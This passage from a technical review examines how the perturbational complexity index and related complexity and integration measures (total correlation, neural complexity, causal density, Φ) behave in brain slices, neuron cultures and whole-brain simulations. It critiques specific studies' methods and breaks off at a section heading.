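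Blocking fast inhibition lets excitation grow unchecked. In the slices, it raised firing during Up states and shortened them, and at high doses the activity approached epileptic discharges. A pulse then produced a large, brief and nearly uniform response, and a grid of such responses compresses well. Blocking slow inhibition lengthened the Up states and made the Down states after them deeper and more regular. All three doses lowered slice PCI in the slow oscillation, but only the highest raised firing significantly, which is further evidence that the index does not track firing. The same drug made little difference in desynchronised tissue, perhaps because the cells that activate GABA-B receptors rarely fire intensely enough in that state.

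Earlier work had tuned the model to reproduce slow oscillations, so the low value in that regime is not very surprising. The rise to 0.14 after the loss of a single current and the different effects of the two kinds of inhibition are better tests, and the model reproduced the direction of change each time. This is reasonable evidence that slice PCI responds to the same changes in a simulation as in the tissue being simulated.

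### Problems with the simulated values

The stimulus is the simulation's weakest point. In a slice, the pulse enters at one spot, so a response on a distant electrode shows that activity travelled there. In the model, the current reaches the neurons under every electrode directly, so activity on an electrode isn't evidence that it travelled there. If the sheet were cut into 20 separate tiles, one under each electrode, every tile would still respond. The responses would also differ, because the tiles' wiring differs at random, and those differences would add to the chunk count. The disconnected network might therefore score nearly as high as the intact one. The later part of the response in the intact model does depend on connections, but the index doesn't measure how far those connections reach. Injecting current into a small cluster of neurons would have avoided the problem with no extra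 work.

According to the article's summary, complexity falls whether inhibition is diminished or enhanced, so the normal level is best. The claim about diminished inhibition has good support from both tissue and model, but the claim about enhanced inhibition rests only on the model's slow-oscillation regime. There, slice PCI was 0.08 at normal inhibition, 0.10 ± 0.01 with 20 per cent more, and 0.09 ± 0.02 with 90 per cent more. Neither increase in inhibition lowered the index below its value at normal inhibition, and the fall from 0.10 to 0.09 is within the margin of error. Barbero-Castillo and colleagues themselves write in their results that the value remained high in strongly inhibited networks. Destexhe and colleagues nevertheless repeat the claim that raising inhibition above the reference level lowers slice PCI.

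The same part of the article connects inhibition to integration. With weak inhibition, waves of activity swept quickly across the whole sheet, which the researchers describe as high integration. With strong inhibition, activity stayed in local patches. They judged this from maps of when each neuron last fired and did not calculate an estimate of integration. If they are right, weakening inhibition raised integration while lowering slice PCI, so a builder using only PCI to track integration would have been misled.

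The index also depends on how many times the experimenter stimulates the slice, which matters when differences are small. In nine slices, Barbero-Castillo and colleagues got 0.092 from 15 pulses, 0.083 from 30, and about the same from 60 or 100. The drop of 0.009 is as large as some of the differences in the inhibition experiment. Pulse strength made no significant difference over a sixfold range. Anyone who scores a simulation can easily check for this effect of pulse number by adding repetitions until the value stops changing.

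Values also differ between studies. Wake-like slices averaged 0.184 in D'Andola's experiments and 0.141 in the later ones, although both used ferret visual cortex. The later study averaged 40 pulses instead of 15, discarded very brief responses, and cooled the slices slightly and lowered their calcium to desynchronise them further. It is hard to say which change mattered most, but the gap between the two studies is about as large as the gap between sleep-like and wake-like activity within the later one.

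PCI also varied among slices in a slow oscillation, from 0.07 to 0.14, so the highest-scoring sleep-like slice matched the average wake-like one. Slice PCI is good at detecting a change in the same slice or a difference between groups, but poor at classifying a single reading. All of these values are far below the clinical threshold of 0.31, but D'Andola and colleagues say that slice PCI "has obviously no relevance for consciousness", since nobody has calibrated it against reports of experience.

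### Cultured neurons without the cortex's wiring

A slice's wiring formed in the animal. In *Spontaneous and Perturbational Complexity in Cortical Cultures* (2021), Colombi, Nieus and colleagues studied neurons without that wiring. They separated the cells of embryonic rat cortex and grew them on plates with 60 electrodes, where the neurons formed new, roughly random connections. After five to seven weeks, the cultures fired in synchronised bursts somewhat like the slow waves of sleep. The researchers then added carbachol to nine cultures, expecting complexity to rise as others had seen in slices.

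As expected, slow rhythms in the spontaneous activity weakened and the bursts broke up. The researchers also calculated neural complexity, an older measure that needs no stimulus. It divides the electrodes into two groups, estimates how much the activity of one group reveals about that of the other, and adds up the results for groups of different sizes. Neural complexity rose by about 130 per cent.

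PCI rose by only 22 per cent, compared with about 80 per cent in slices and 100 per cent from deep sleep to waking in people. One culture's response became so sparse under carbachol that the entropy term H shrank and raised the index, a milder version of the problem with nearly empty grids. Without that culture, the rise was 11 per cent and no longer statistically significant. When the researchers computed PCI from the slower electrical field around the neurons instead of their spikes, it barely changed, from 0.207 to 0.214.

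The cultures' initial response to the pulse shrank under carbachol, as it does when people wake, but they did not produce the later waves seen in slices and in people.

Colombi and colleagues conclude that arousal chemistry may not be enough without suitable wiring, such as strong sideways connections and feedback loops. They may be right, but the drugs differed as well as the wiring. Their cultures received carbachol alone, at 40 times the concentration that D'Andola and colleagues used together with norepinephrine, and they suggest trying a mixture of drugs next. The simulated patch also complicates their argument. Its wiring is also random, except that neurons connect only to near neighbours, yet its slice PCI rose by three-quarters when the modellers removed the potassium leak. Perhaps the local connections provide enough structure, or perhaps stimulating every neuron at once made PCI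 more likely to rise.

Neural complexity jumped as the neurons became less coordinated, with weaker correlations between electrodes and more uneven firing rates. Colombi and colleagues suspect that extra noise in individual neurons caused the jump, much as noise can raise Lempel-Ziv complexity. Part of the reason may be that a bursting culture is silent most of the time, so the activity of one half carries little information about the other. Once firing spreads out, the halves can share more information even if they are less closely linked.

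Absolute PCI values mean little outside the setting that produced them. The cultures scored around 0.2 before any drug, more than the wake-like ferret slices. One reached 0.35 under carbachol, which is above the clinical threshold, though nobody would take this as evidence that randomly connected rat neurons were conscious. The cultures may have scored higher partly because Colombi and colleagues accepted activity as significant at the 5 per cent level, while D'Andola and colleagues required 0.1 per cent, so more chance activity could have entered the cultures' grids. Colombi and colleagues warn against comparing values across cultures, slices and people.

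### Larger and more detailed circuits

Almost no measurements of perturbational complexity on more realistic simulated circuits have been published. As of December 2026, the 2,500-neuron sheet appears to be the only simulated patch of cortex with a published slice PCI. Sanchez-Vives and colleagues list about three dozen models of slow oscillations but note PCI measurements for only two groups, models of slices and models of whole brains. The list includes a cortical sheet with 70 billion synapses and an anatomically detailed reconstruction of a cortical microcircuit, but notes no PCI measurement for either. A conference abstract, *Bridging Cellular, Circuit, and Network Mechanisms in Consciousness and Its Disorders* (2025), suggests a reason. Researchers who model consciousness have mostly worked at the scale of the whole brain and, according to the abstract, may be missing useful detail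 in small circuits.

Some groups already run simulations that come close to a PCI experiment. *Cell-type-specific firing patterns in a V1 cortical column model* presents a spiking model of a column of mouse visual cortex, with pyramidal cells and three types of inhibitory neuron in their proper layers. The modellers stimulate chosen groups of cells while the network is in different regimes, as a PCI experiment requires, but they report the results as firing patterns. Destexhe and colleagues describe a layered sheet of 4 by 4 millimetres, whose modellers apply a brief, local pulse through its thalamic input and track how the activity spreads. Either model could yield a PCI if someone repeated the stimulus enough times and ran the rest of the calculation.

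Other recent work on small networks uses related measures instead:

- *Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity* (2026) simulates cultures that consist of connected modules and measures the variety of their population activity without a stimulus. As the modellers turned up the noise and the strength of excitation, firing and synchrony increased, but complexity peaked in between. This is better support for an intermediate optimum than the inhibition experiment provides, though for a different measure. The measure is undefined when activity is too sparse to produce detectable population peaks, so a very quiet circuit gets no score at all, which is safer than a spuriously high one.
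- *From communication to computation in neurons-on-a-chip* (2026) combines several measures of simulated neurons on a chip into one index. Sixty per cent of its weight goes to features of the activity itself, such as how varied the spikes are and how regularly neurons fire. Neurons could show most of these without influencing one another. Measures of communication between neurons get 30 per cent, and the structure of the network gets the rest.
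- *Stimulus-Evoked Network Dynamics in Human Cortical Organoids* (2026) works with living tissue, small balls of human cortical cells grown from stem cells. Its "effective integration capacity" is a measure of reach: it equals 1 if a stimulus activates only nearby sites and exceeds 1 if activity passes along several links. A response could travel far and score well on this measure while being completely uniform, which PCI would penalise.

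*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) simulates the brain and nerve cord of an adult female fruit fly to test whether the wiring alone produces sensible behaviour. The model has 172,433 units and nearly 12 million connections. The modellers kept about 6,400 units that the wiring map classifies as non-neuronal, mostly supporting cells called glia. As with the cortical simulations, nobody appears to have published a PCI for this or any other simulated insect brain, although this one runs in Brian 2, a widely used free program, and would not be difficult to stimulate repeatedly.

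Interpreting the result would be harder. According to Sanchez-Vives and colleagues, a slow oscillation needs at least recurrent connections and some form of adaptation, which makes neurons less excitable as they fire. The plain leaky neurons in Eon's fly have no adaptation, so a network of them cannot enter a Down state the way a slice of cortex does. The main thing that keeps PCI low in sleeping tissue would be missing, and the network could score high simply because its builders left out the currents that make real neurons adapt.

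## Complexity measured in simulated whole brains

Whole-brain simulations are useful for testing how adaptation affects PCI, because a modeller can change adaptation in every region without changing the connections. They also resemble clinical recordings more closely than slices do, since they produce activity in dozens of regions across both hemispheres. However, each region is only a neural mass model.

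Most of this work runs on The Virtual Brain, a free simulator. The user supplies a map of the nerve fibres between regions and chooses the equations for each region. Signals between regions arrive after a delay that depends on fibre length, and a single number, the global coupling, scales the strength of all connections.

### How modellers stimulate and score a simulated brain

Five studies on this simulator differ mainly in what the modellers changed. Goldman and colleagues changed how strongly neurons adapt. In *A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity*, Sacha, Tesler and colleagues (2025) also changed the timing of synapses to imitate anaesthetics. Breyton and colleagues changed the global coupling. In *Emergent complexity and rhythms in evoked and spontaneous dynamics*, Gaglioti, Cardinale and colleagues (2025) compared a model's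 default settings with settings tuned to resemble a waking brain. In *Investigating the Impact of Local Manipulations on Spontaneous and Evoked Brain Complexity*, Gaglioti, Nieus and colleagues (2024) silenced parts of the brain.

| Study | Regions or nodes | Stimulus | Response window | Runs averaged before scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman and colleagues | 68 | 50 ms, one frontal region | 0.3 s | None |
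| Sacha and colleagues | 68 | 50 ms, one frontal region | 0.3 s | None |
| Breyton and colleagues | 84 | Brief current, 17 regions in turn | 10 s | None |
| Gaglioti and colleagues, 2024 | 76 | 5 ms, 12 regions in turn | 0.5 s | 300 |
| Gaglioti and colleagues, 2025 | 998 | 2 ms, 27 neighbouring nodes | Up to 0.7 s | 200 |

Goldman, Sacha and their colleagues use repeated runs to set the significance threshold but score each run separately, so a large enough random fluctuation in a single run can enter the grid. Breyton and colleagues apply no significance test and rely on comparison with an unstimulated run, so spontaneous activity enters their grid too.

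Goldman et al. and Sacha et al. also print a formula that divides the chunk count by the entropy H but omits the usual correction for the length of the record. The omission does not affect which condition scores higher, because all the grids within one study have the same size. However, scores computed with the printed formula are not on the usual scale from 0 to 1. Both articles plot the scores and discuss only how the conditions rank.

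### Adaptation and the timing of synapses

In Goldman's model, each region represents a network of 10,000 neurons, 80% of them excitatory. Only the excitatory neurons adapt, and the modellers set how many picoamperes (pA) each spike adds to the current that makes them harder to fire.

Without adaptation, a region stays near a state of steady firing. With strong adaptation, it alternates between that state and near-silence, much as a slice does, producing a slow oscillation. At 0 pA, the simulated brain's activity was irregular, with most power near 10 cycles per second, as in a person resting awake. At 60 pA, it produced slow waves, mostly below 5 cycles per second.

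Goldman and colleagues then stimulated a region at the front of the right hemisphere. In the sleep-like regime, the response was large and simple and stayed near the site. In the wake-like regime, it was weaker but reached more regions and lasted longer. Clinicians see the same pattern in people, and the modellers reproduced it by changing only one cellular property.

As adaptation increased, PCI remained high at 0, 20 and 40 pA, then fell sharply between 40 and 60 pA. If real or emulated brains behave like this, someone monitoring PCI while slowly changing the neurons would get little warning before it changed abruptly.

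Correlations between regions, by contrast, were stronger in the sleep-like regime because the slow waves linked activity in distant regions. Correlation is the simplest estimate of how closely the parts of a network are related, and on this evidence it can rise while the network's response to a stimulus becomes simpler.

The modellers tried three stimulus strengths, one a tenth the size of the background noise. The gap between wake-like and sleep-like PCI was clearest for the weaker stimuli. This is odd because a very weak stimulus should have little detectable effect in a single run, so some of the gap may come from differences in ongoing activity that passed the threshold. Scoring runs with no stimulus in the same way would settle this, but the article describes no such control.

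The switch from irregular activity to slow waves was robust in a scan of 675,840 parameter combinations, although the scan covered only spontaneous activity. Goldman and colleagues shuffled the connection weights between regions, which destroyed the characteristic distance over which slow waves stayed synchronized. They did not report PCI for the shuffled brain, so their study does not show how much the score depends on human wiring. They say that networks wired differently could reproduce many of their results.

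#### Simulated anaesthesia

Sacha and colleagues extended this model to anaesthetics by changing how quickly synaptic currents decay. They made inhibitory currents decay more slowly to represent propofol, which strengthens inhibition by keeping the channels of GABA-A receptors open for longer. They made excitatory currents decay faster to represent ketamine and xenon, which shorten excitatory signals by blocking NMDA receptors, a type of glutamate receptor.

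To see why either change might produce slow waves, they gave a network of 10,000 spiking neurons a brief input and timed how long the activity outlasted it. With normal synapses and little adaptation, the activity sustained itself. Above a critical level of adaptation, it died out. Slower inhibition or faster excitation lowered that critical level, so a drug could cause the network to alternate between Up and Down states at a level of adaptation that would otherwise allow sustained activity.

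| Simulated state | Adaptation | Excitatory decay | Inhibitory decay | PCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waking | 5 pA | 5 ms | 5 ms | Highest |
| Deep sleep | 120 pA | 5 ms | 5 ms | Lower |
| NMDA blockade (ketamine, xenon) | 30 pA | 3.75 ms | 5 ms | Lower than in sleep |
| GABA-A potentiation (propofol) | 30 pA | 5 ms | 7 ms | Lower than in sleep |

Across 60 runs per condition, simulated waking scored far above the other three conditions, and the two kinds of anaesthesia did not differ significantly. However, the anaesthesia runs changed both the synapses and the adaptation, which rose from 5 to 30 pA. Goldman's PCI was still high at 40 pA with normal synapses, so the extra adaptation probably does not explain the drop by itself. A run at 30 pA with normal synapses would have tested this directly.

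Sacha's sleep runs have a different weakness because they set adaptation to 120 pA. Goldman and colleagues warn that the equations become imprecise above 100 pA, where they no longer match the spiking network they summarise. The low PCI in these runs is plausible, given the drop that Goldman found at 60 pA, but the finding that anaesthesia scores below sleep depends on a setting where the model is least reliable.

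A larger problem is that the simulated NMDA blockade lowered PCI as much as the simulated propofol did, yet people under ketamine anaesthesia keep a high PCI and report vivid dreams afterwards. Sacha and colleagues compare their results with human recordings under midazolam, xenon and propofol, all of which lower PCI, but they don't include ketamine. Xenon and ketamine both block NMDA receptors, and the model represents them by the same change to the same parameter. It therefore has to give them the same PCI, although people's brains respond to them very differently.

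The simulated drug also weakens excitation equally in every neuron. This version of the model therefore cannot reproduce a mechanism often used to explain ketamine's effects, in which the drug acts more strongly on inhibitory cells and so releases excitatory cells from inhibition.

The model correctly reproduced ketamine's effect on a resting measure, how closely the pattern of correlations between brain regions resembles the map of nerve fibres. In people, propofol and deep sleep increase this resemblance and ketamine does not, and the simulation matched all three results. It still gave the wrong PCI for ketamine, so matching resting recordings is not enough to validate a simulated PCI.

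### Global coupling and the simulation PCI ratio

Breyton and colleagues used simpler equations with no adaptation. Each of the model's 84 regions can be in an Up state, with high firing, or a Down state, with low firing, and noise occasionally switches it from one to the other. The network's behavior depends mostly on the global coupling, G.

When G is low, regions flip more or less independently, and if the noise is also weak, most stay Down. When G is high, regions receive so much input that most stay Up, and only a few weakly connected ones remain Down. At intermediate G, one region's flip can set off cascades of flips in others, which vary in size and duration. Some of the patterns recur, but their order is hard to predict.

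The simulation PCI ratio, which compares a stimulated run with the same run without stimulation, peaked near G = 0.55, where the stimulated value was about five times the baseline in the best case. Well away from that value of G, the ratio stayed close to 1 because the stimulus made little difference.

The stimulus could raise complexity most at the same values of G where it could also lower it most. A stimulus at the right moment starts a cascade, but one during a cascade can end it. Breyton and colleagues report the highest ratio for each setting, as clinicians do with PCI, so the fivefold figure leaves out the cases where stimulation reduced complexity.

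#### Why Lempel-Ziv complexity stays high when the ratio falls

The modellers also measured the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the simulated brain's spontaneous activity. It was low under weak coupling, jumped as G passed the value where the ratio peaked, and stayed high as G increased further. Beyond the peak, Lempel-Ziv complexity therefore indicates a complex brain even though the ratio indicates an unresponsive one.

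The ratio divides the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the stimulated run by that of the unstimulated run, so it measures a change in complexity rather than its level. If the unstimulated run scores 0.04 and the stimulated run 0.20, the ratio is 5. If both runs score 0.50, the activity is far more varied, but the ratio is 1. Under strong coupling, the network has settled into a pattern that a single stimulus cannot dislodge, so the two runs have about the same complexity, whether high or low. A ratio near 1 therefore cannot distinguish a nearly silent brain from an active one that the stimulus barely affects. The ratio is informative only alongside the baseline value, and it has no obvious equivalent to the clinical threshold.

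It is less clear why Lempel-Ziv complexity is high when most regions are stuck in the Up state, since a grid of all ones compresses as well as a grid of all zeros. The most likely explanation is that the firing rate fluctuates within the Up state. In these equations the rate spirals in towards its resting value, and noise keeps disturbing it. Each time the rate dips below the cut-off between Up and Down, an entry changes from 1 to 0, and scattered changes are hard to compress. The high complexity would then come from noise inside each region and would be a poor measure of how the regions interact.

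If so, the cut-off matters a great deal. Breyton and colleagues set it at a firing rate of 0.7 (in the model's own units) by looking at the traces and trying to limit misclassified moments. A lower cut-off might turn the flickering rows into solid ones and remove much of the plateau. Repeating the analysis with several cut-offs would test this.

#### How solid the peak is

The modellers stimulated 17 of the 68 cortical regions. They ran 140 trials per region for G between 0.52 and 0.57 at moderate noise, and 6 per region at all other settings. Each reported ratio is the highest from 2,380 trials near the peak, or from 102 elsewhere. More trials tend to give a higher maximum, so this design exaggerates the peak to some extent.

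Fluidity, which is how much the pattern of correlations between regions reorganises over time, also peaked near the same coupling. This is independent evidence that the model's behaviour changes there, because fluidity uses only spontaneous activity and involves no choice of a best trial.

The ten-second window is another problem, which Breyton and colleagues name as a major limitation. A person's response to a magnetic pulse is over within a few hundred milliseconds, whereas ten seconds of simulated activity mostly shows whether the stimulus started or stopped a cascade. They argue that their equations have no built-in timescale, so seconds in the model need not correspond to seconds in a brain. That is fair, but the ratio then measures whether a stimulus can tip a network into a different pattern of activity, which is a looser idea than PCI.

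To test the model against people, they analysed resting EEG from 15 volunteers, recorded awake and under propofol, xenon or ketamine. Fluidity, as PCI had, separated without error the recordings of people who later reported an experience from those of people who did not. Lempel-Ziv complexity did less well. It fell in all five people given propofol, but its waking and xenon values overlapped in two of the five given xenon.

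The model loses responsiveness when coupling is too weak or too strong, but only weak coupling also lowers Lempel-Ziv complexity. The propofol recordings fit weak coupling better. The comparison is loose, because the EEG analysis used a different cut-off and anaesthetics do more than scale connections, but it suggests that the two measures together can identify a state that would be misclassified using either alone. For example, a simulated brain with high Lempel-Ziv complexity and little response to stimulation may be too strongly coupled.

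### Tuning a model until it resembles a waking brain

Gaglioti and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of a 998-node model with the same wiring map. One used the simulator's default settings. For the other, they tripled the global coupling, slowed the dynamics, and adjusted some parameters inside each node.

In the default brain, nearly every node oscillated at about 21 cycles per second, and the response to a stimulus stayed near the stimulated site and died out quickly. In the tuned brain, the dominant rhythm was 11.7 cycles per second, within the alpha range typical of people resting with their eyes closed. Its nodes differed widely in how often they became active, and its activity also fluctuated very slowly, about once per 100 seconds. A stimulus reached distant areas, and its effects lasted almost 2.5 times as long as in the default brain. The slower dynamics explain only part of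 this difference, since alone they would make the response last about 1.7 times as long.

PCI was 0.54 in the tuned brain and 0.39 in the default one. Both are above the clinical threshold of 0.31, but Gaglioti and colleagues warn that the absolute values can't be reliably compared with published ones, which depend heavily on how researchers record the EEG and estimate its sources. They treat only the difference between the two versions as meaningful, and note that it resembles the difference between healthy people and people with reduced consciousness.

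The difference between the two scores also needs careful interpretation, because the modellers chose the tuned settings partly for their complex responses to stimulation. A high PCI was therefore one of the goals and cannot also count as a test of the model. The low-scoring version does not model any unconscious state. It is a network with a uniform fast rhythm, which no patient has. Its response was brief and local but still scored 0.39, much higher than a brief and local response scores in a person.

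Tuning also depends on what the modellers decide a waking brain should look like. In the 2024 study, Gaglioti and colleagues chose the global coupling at which correlations between regions best matched the map of nerve fibres. The evoked response was also largest there, consistent with Breyton's finding that responsiveness peaks at an intermediate coupling. But Sacha and colleagues treat a close match between correlations and fibres as a sign of unconsciousness, because the match becomes closer under propofol and in deep sleep. Both can be right if the match depends on several properties of a brain at once, in which case the match alone can't show whether a simulated brain is in a waking regime.

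Values of the coupling G are meaningful only within the model in which they were set, because G multiplies connection weights that each group has scaled in its own way. The best value was 0.55 in Breyton's model and 4 in the 2024 model, and the 2025 model used 3.

### Silencing parts of a simulated brain

In the 2024 study, Gaglioti and colleagues tested how silencing part of an otherwise active simulated brain affects its complexity. Their main wiring map has 76 areas and comes largely from tracing experiments in macaques. They silenced three neighbouring areas at a time, about 4 per cent of the total, by removing the areas' excitatory input and increasing inhibition until they stopped firing. They repeated this for 20 different groups of areas in the right hemisphere. For each group, they stimulated 12 areas of that hemisphere in turn, with 500 runs at each.

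PCI fell for all 20 groups when they averaged over the stimulated areas, though the size of the drop varied a great deal with the combination of stimulated and silenced areas. When they stimulated the lower part of the right parietal lobe, the intact brain scored 0.49. Two examples show how differently a response can lose complexity:

- With two visual areas and a nearby part of the cingulate cortex silenced, PCI fell to 0.25. The response still lasted, but it kept involving the same areas and did not cross to the other hemisphere. The entropy of the grid was 0.79, as in the intact brain, so roughly as much of the grid was active and only the variety had gone.
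- With the posterior insula and two neighbouring areas silenced, PCI fell to 0.37. The response did cross to the other hemisphere, but it was over quickly.

Silencing removes at most three rows of activity, or 4 per cent of the grid, which is far too little to halve the score. The rest of the drop must come from the areas still working. The researchers repeated the experiment on a human map with 998 nodes, silencing about 40 at a time. PCI again fell in all 20 cases, and by more than in the smaller model. The researchers attribute the larger drop to greater damage to both local and long-range connections.

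Lempel-Ziv complexity did not capture most of this, and in 12 of the 20 cases it was not significantly different from its value in the intact brain. Gaglioti and colleagues found that the average firing rate and the strength of correlations between areas together explained 98 per cent of its variation across conditions. It rose with the firing rate and fell as correlations strengthened. Silencing lowers the firing rate in the rest of the brain, which lowers Lempel-Ziv complexity. It also weakens correlations, which raises complexity, so the two effects can largely cancel out.

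When brain areas lose contact with one another, their activity becomes more independent, and more independent signals are harder to compress. This explains the result in the model. The Lempel-Ziv complexity of spontaneous activity may therefore not fall when a brain loses integration, which makes it a poor way to monitor that loss. PCI does better because a high value requires the effects of a stimulus to spread between areas.

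The model does not show what would happen over time, because its connections never change and the surviving areas cannot compensate for a silenced area as they might in a living brain. The stimulated areas were always in the damaged hemisphere, as they are when clinicians test the tissue around an injury. The scores might have fallen less with stimulation on the intact side.

### Other models and another meaning of complexity

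Some groups have stimulated whole-brain models without calculating PCI. Spiegler and colleagues (2016) put the same simple oscillator in every node of a human wiring map and stimulated one area at a time. Many responses resembled networks seen in brain scans of resting people. Goldman and colleagues point out that the parameters of such oscillators do not correspond to anything in a neuron, so the model cannot show what a drug or a change in brain chemistry would do.

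Deco, Cabral and colleagues (2018) fitted an oscillator model to brain scans of people awake and in deep sleep, then disturbed it and timed its return to normal. The model fitted to waking scans took longer to recover. This is consistent with the longer responses of waking brains, but recovery time does not measure how varied the response is, because a network could settle slowly even if its response is very simple.

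Bensaid, Modolo and colleagues (2019), in *COALIA*, simulated scalp EEG using a brain model with a thalamus and several types of inhibitory neuron. They reproduced the difference in complexity between the responses of healthy volunteers and patients by changing how strongly the thalamus and cortex influence each other. Adaptation, synaptic timing, global coupling and silent regions can also make a simulated response simple, and a low score does not identify the cause.

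Statistical complexity, despite its similar name, can move in the opposite direction from PCI. *Characterizing sleep stages through the complexity-weighted-entropy plane in human intracranial data* (De Lucas, Dalla Porta and colleagues, 2025) analysed intracranial recordings from 65 epilepsy patients. The study converted each signal into patterns that record only the rank order of six samples spaced 40 milliseconds apart. It counted how often each of the 720 possible patterns occurred, giving more weight to patterns from large fluctuations, and calculated an entropy and a statistical complexity from these frequencies.

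Statistical complexity is the entropy of a signal's pattern frequencies multiplied by a measure of how far those frequencies are from being equal. It is zero for white noise, because all patterns occur equally often, and for a signal that repeats a single pattern, because the entropy is zero. It is highest for signals between these extremes.

From waking through REM sleep to deep sleep, entropy fell and statistical complexity rose. Waking signals are close to the noisy end of the range, where statistical complexity is near zero by construction, and slow waves move the signals towards the middle. De Lucas and colleagues state that the rise reflects more structure in the patterns, not a general increase in the complexity of brain activity. They computed statistical complexity separately for each recording channel, so it does not measure integration.

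In a version of Goldman's model, raising adaptation from 40 to 95 pA increased the statistical complexity of the simulated signals, as in the patients' signals. In Goldman's own runs, PCI collapsed between 40 and 60 pA. Because the same change raises one measure and lowers the other, a report that complexity rose in a simulation means little unless it names the measure.

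## Estimates of integration and what they cost to compute on a simulation

PCI and its simulated versions show whether the effects of a stimulus spread through a network and keep changing. Integration estimates are meant to measure how strongly one part of the network depends on the rest, which PCI and its simulated versions don't. Someone who has just joined two circuits would want to know this. Some estimates take seconds to compute on a few thousand neurons. Φ, the only one based on an explicit theory of consciousness, is infeasible to compute for more than about a dozen units.

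### Total correlation and the problem of size

Total correlation is the sum of the parts' entropies minus the entropy of the whole, where entropy is the average uncertainty about a state, in bits:

TC = H(X₁) + H(X₂) + … + H(X_N) − H(X₁, X₂, …, X_N)

Two fair coins tossed separately have a total correlation of 0. If someone glues them together so they always land the same way, each coin still has one bit of entropy, but the pair has only one bit, so the total correlation is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit.

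The entropy of a whole network is hard to estimate in general, because the number of possible joint states doubles with every on-off unit. It is much easier if the units' activity follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, since the entropy then depends only on how the units vary and vary together. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, give the formula. If every pair of units has the same correlation ρ, the total correlation works out as

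TC = −½ log₂[(1 − ρ)^(N−1) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)]

Suppose ρ is 0.1, a weak correlation at which one unit predicts about 1 per cent of another's variance. Two such units have a total correlation of 0.007 bits, ten have 0.22 bits and a hundred have 5.8 bits. The estimate rises 26-fold between ten and a hundred units although no pair is more strongly linked. Dividing by the number of units only partly corrects for this, since the value per unit still rises from 0.022 to 0.058 bits. A builder therefore learns little from a rise in total correlation after adding neurons unless the estimate is corrected for size.

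Short recordings make this worse. A hundred independent Gaussian units, recorded for 1,000 time steps, would appear to have a total correlation of about 3.7 bits, because chance correlations in a finite sample are never exactly zero. With fewer time steps than units, the formula gives infinity. A simulation can run for longer, and the calculation is trivial for 2,500 neurons. For the ten million neurons of the simulated mouse cortex, it would need a table of about 50 trillion correlations, so anyone scoring a network of that size would have to sample neurons or average them into groups.

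### Neural complexity, functional complexity and causal density

Total correlation rewards any kind of coupling, including the uniform coupling of a seizure. Tononi, Sporns and Edelman proposed neural complexity in 1994 to capture integration and differentiation together. *Generalized decomposition of multivariate information* writes it in terms of total correlation:

C_N = Σ [(k/N) × TC(whole) − average TC of all groups of k units], summed over k from 1 to N

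If total correlation were spread evenly, a group containing a third of the units would have a third of it. Neural complexity adds up, across group sizes, how far the average group falls short of its share. According to *Generalized decomposition of multivariate information*, it is highest when units within small groups are nearly independent but the whole system is not, and low when all units are either independent or synchronised. *Functional complexity emerging from anatomical constraints in the brain* describes how Tononi and Sporns later rewired random networks step by step, keeping the changes that raised neural complexity. The networks became modular, with dense clusters and fewer links between them.

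The averaging takes the most computation, because the number of groups doubles with every added unit. Colombi and colleagues sampled 100 random splits at each of six group sizes for their 60-electrode cultures, which can be divided into equal halves in about 6 × 10¹⁶ ways. They also averaged the firing within each group before comparing the groups, which made the calculation manageable but discarded the patterns inside each group.

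Functional complexity is far cheaper. It needs only the correlation between each pair of units. The researcher sorts the correlations by size into m equal bins between 0 and 1, and compares the share in each bin, p, with an even spread:

C = 1 − m/(2(m − 1)) × Σ |p − 1/m|

C is 0 if every correlation falls into one bin and 1 if the correlations spread evenly over all the bins. Functional complexity therefore depends on the variety of links in a network and hardly at all on their strength.

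Causal density uses time as well. Its ingredient is transfer entropy, the extent to which knowing one unit's present state improves a prediction of another unit's next state, given the present state of everything else. Causal density is the average over all ordered pairs:

CD = Σ TE(i → j, given the rest) / (N(N − 1))

Mediano and colleagues point out that it is zero both in a network without interactions and in a perfectly integrated one, where no unit adds information beyond what the others provide.

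The weakly correlated Gaussian units show how differently these estimates behave. Suppose the units have no connections and correlate only because each receives a little of the same random input, drawn anew at every time step.

| Estimate | 10 units | 100 units | 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total correlation (bits) | 0.22 | 5.8 | 73 |
| Mutual information between two equal halves (bits) | 0.10 | 0.91 | 2.4 |
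| Neural complexity (bits) | 0.33 | 34 | 1,011 |
| Functional complexity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Causal density | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neural complexity grows even faster than total correlation because it adds a term for every group size. *Neuronal avalanche dynamics and functional connectivity elucidate information propagation in vitro*, a study of cultured neurons, divides it by the number of units, which slows the growth but doesn't stop it.

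Causal density gives the right answer here, since no unit influences another, but it has the opposite problem with size. Its average over ordered pairs will usually fall as the circuit grows, even if every neuron receives as much influence as before. This is because a neuron's number of inputs in a brain does not grow in proportion to the network. If each neuron has ten inputs, about a tenth of all ordered pairs are linked in a network of 100 neurons and about a hundredth in a network of 1,000.

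Functional complexity is 0 because all the correlations are equal. It would also be 0 if they were all 0.9, so it does not distinguish a barely connected network from a strongly synchronized one.

### What an exact value of Φ requires

All of these estimates describe activity that a network happens to produce, whereas Φ describes what the network's mechanisms could do, including in states it never visits. Mayner, Marshall and colleagues (2018) explain in *PyPhi* how their free program calculates Φ under version 3.0 of integrated information theory.

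The program starts from a table giving the probability of each possible next state for each possible current state. For each group of units, it calculates how the group's current state constrains the network's previous and next states. To test whether the group acts as a whole, the program cuts connections by replacing their signals with noise, and measures how much of the constraint disappears. It tries every permitted cut and keeps the one that removes the least constraint, so a group contributes nothing if some cut removes none.

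The surviving constraints form the network's cause-effect structure. The program next cuts the network in two, removing the connections from one part to the other but not those running back, and recalculates the whole structure. Φ is the distance between the intact structure and the cut one, again for the cut that changes the structure least. The program repeats all of this for every subset of units, because the theory counts only the subset with the highest Φ. In version 4.0 of the theory, a separate quantity, system integrated information, is used to select the subset, and Φ is a sum over that subset's constraints and the relations among them.

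Mayner and colleagues work through a network of three logic gates in a state where Φ is 1.92 and the weakest link is the set of connections from the first two gates to the third. Virmani and Nagaraj (2016), in *A Compression-Complexity Measure of Integrated Information*, calculated Φ for all eight states of a network of an OR, an AND and an XOR gate and found values from 0.25 to 1.917.

#### Interventions are easy and the search is not

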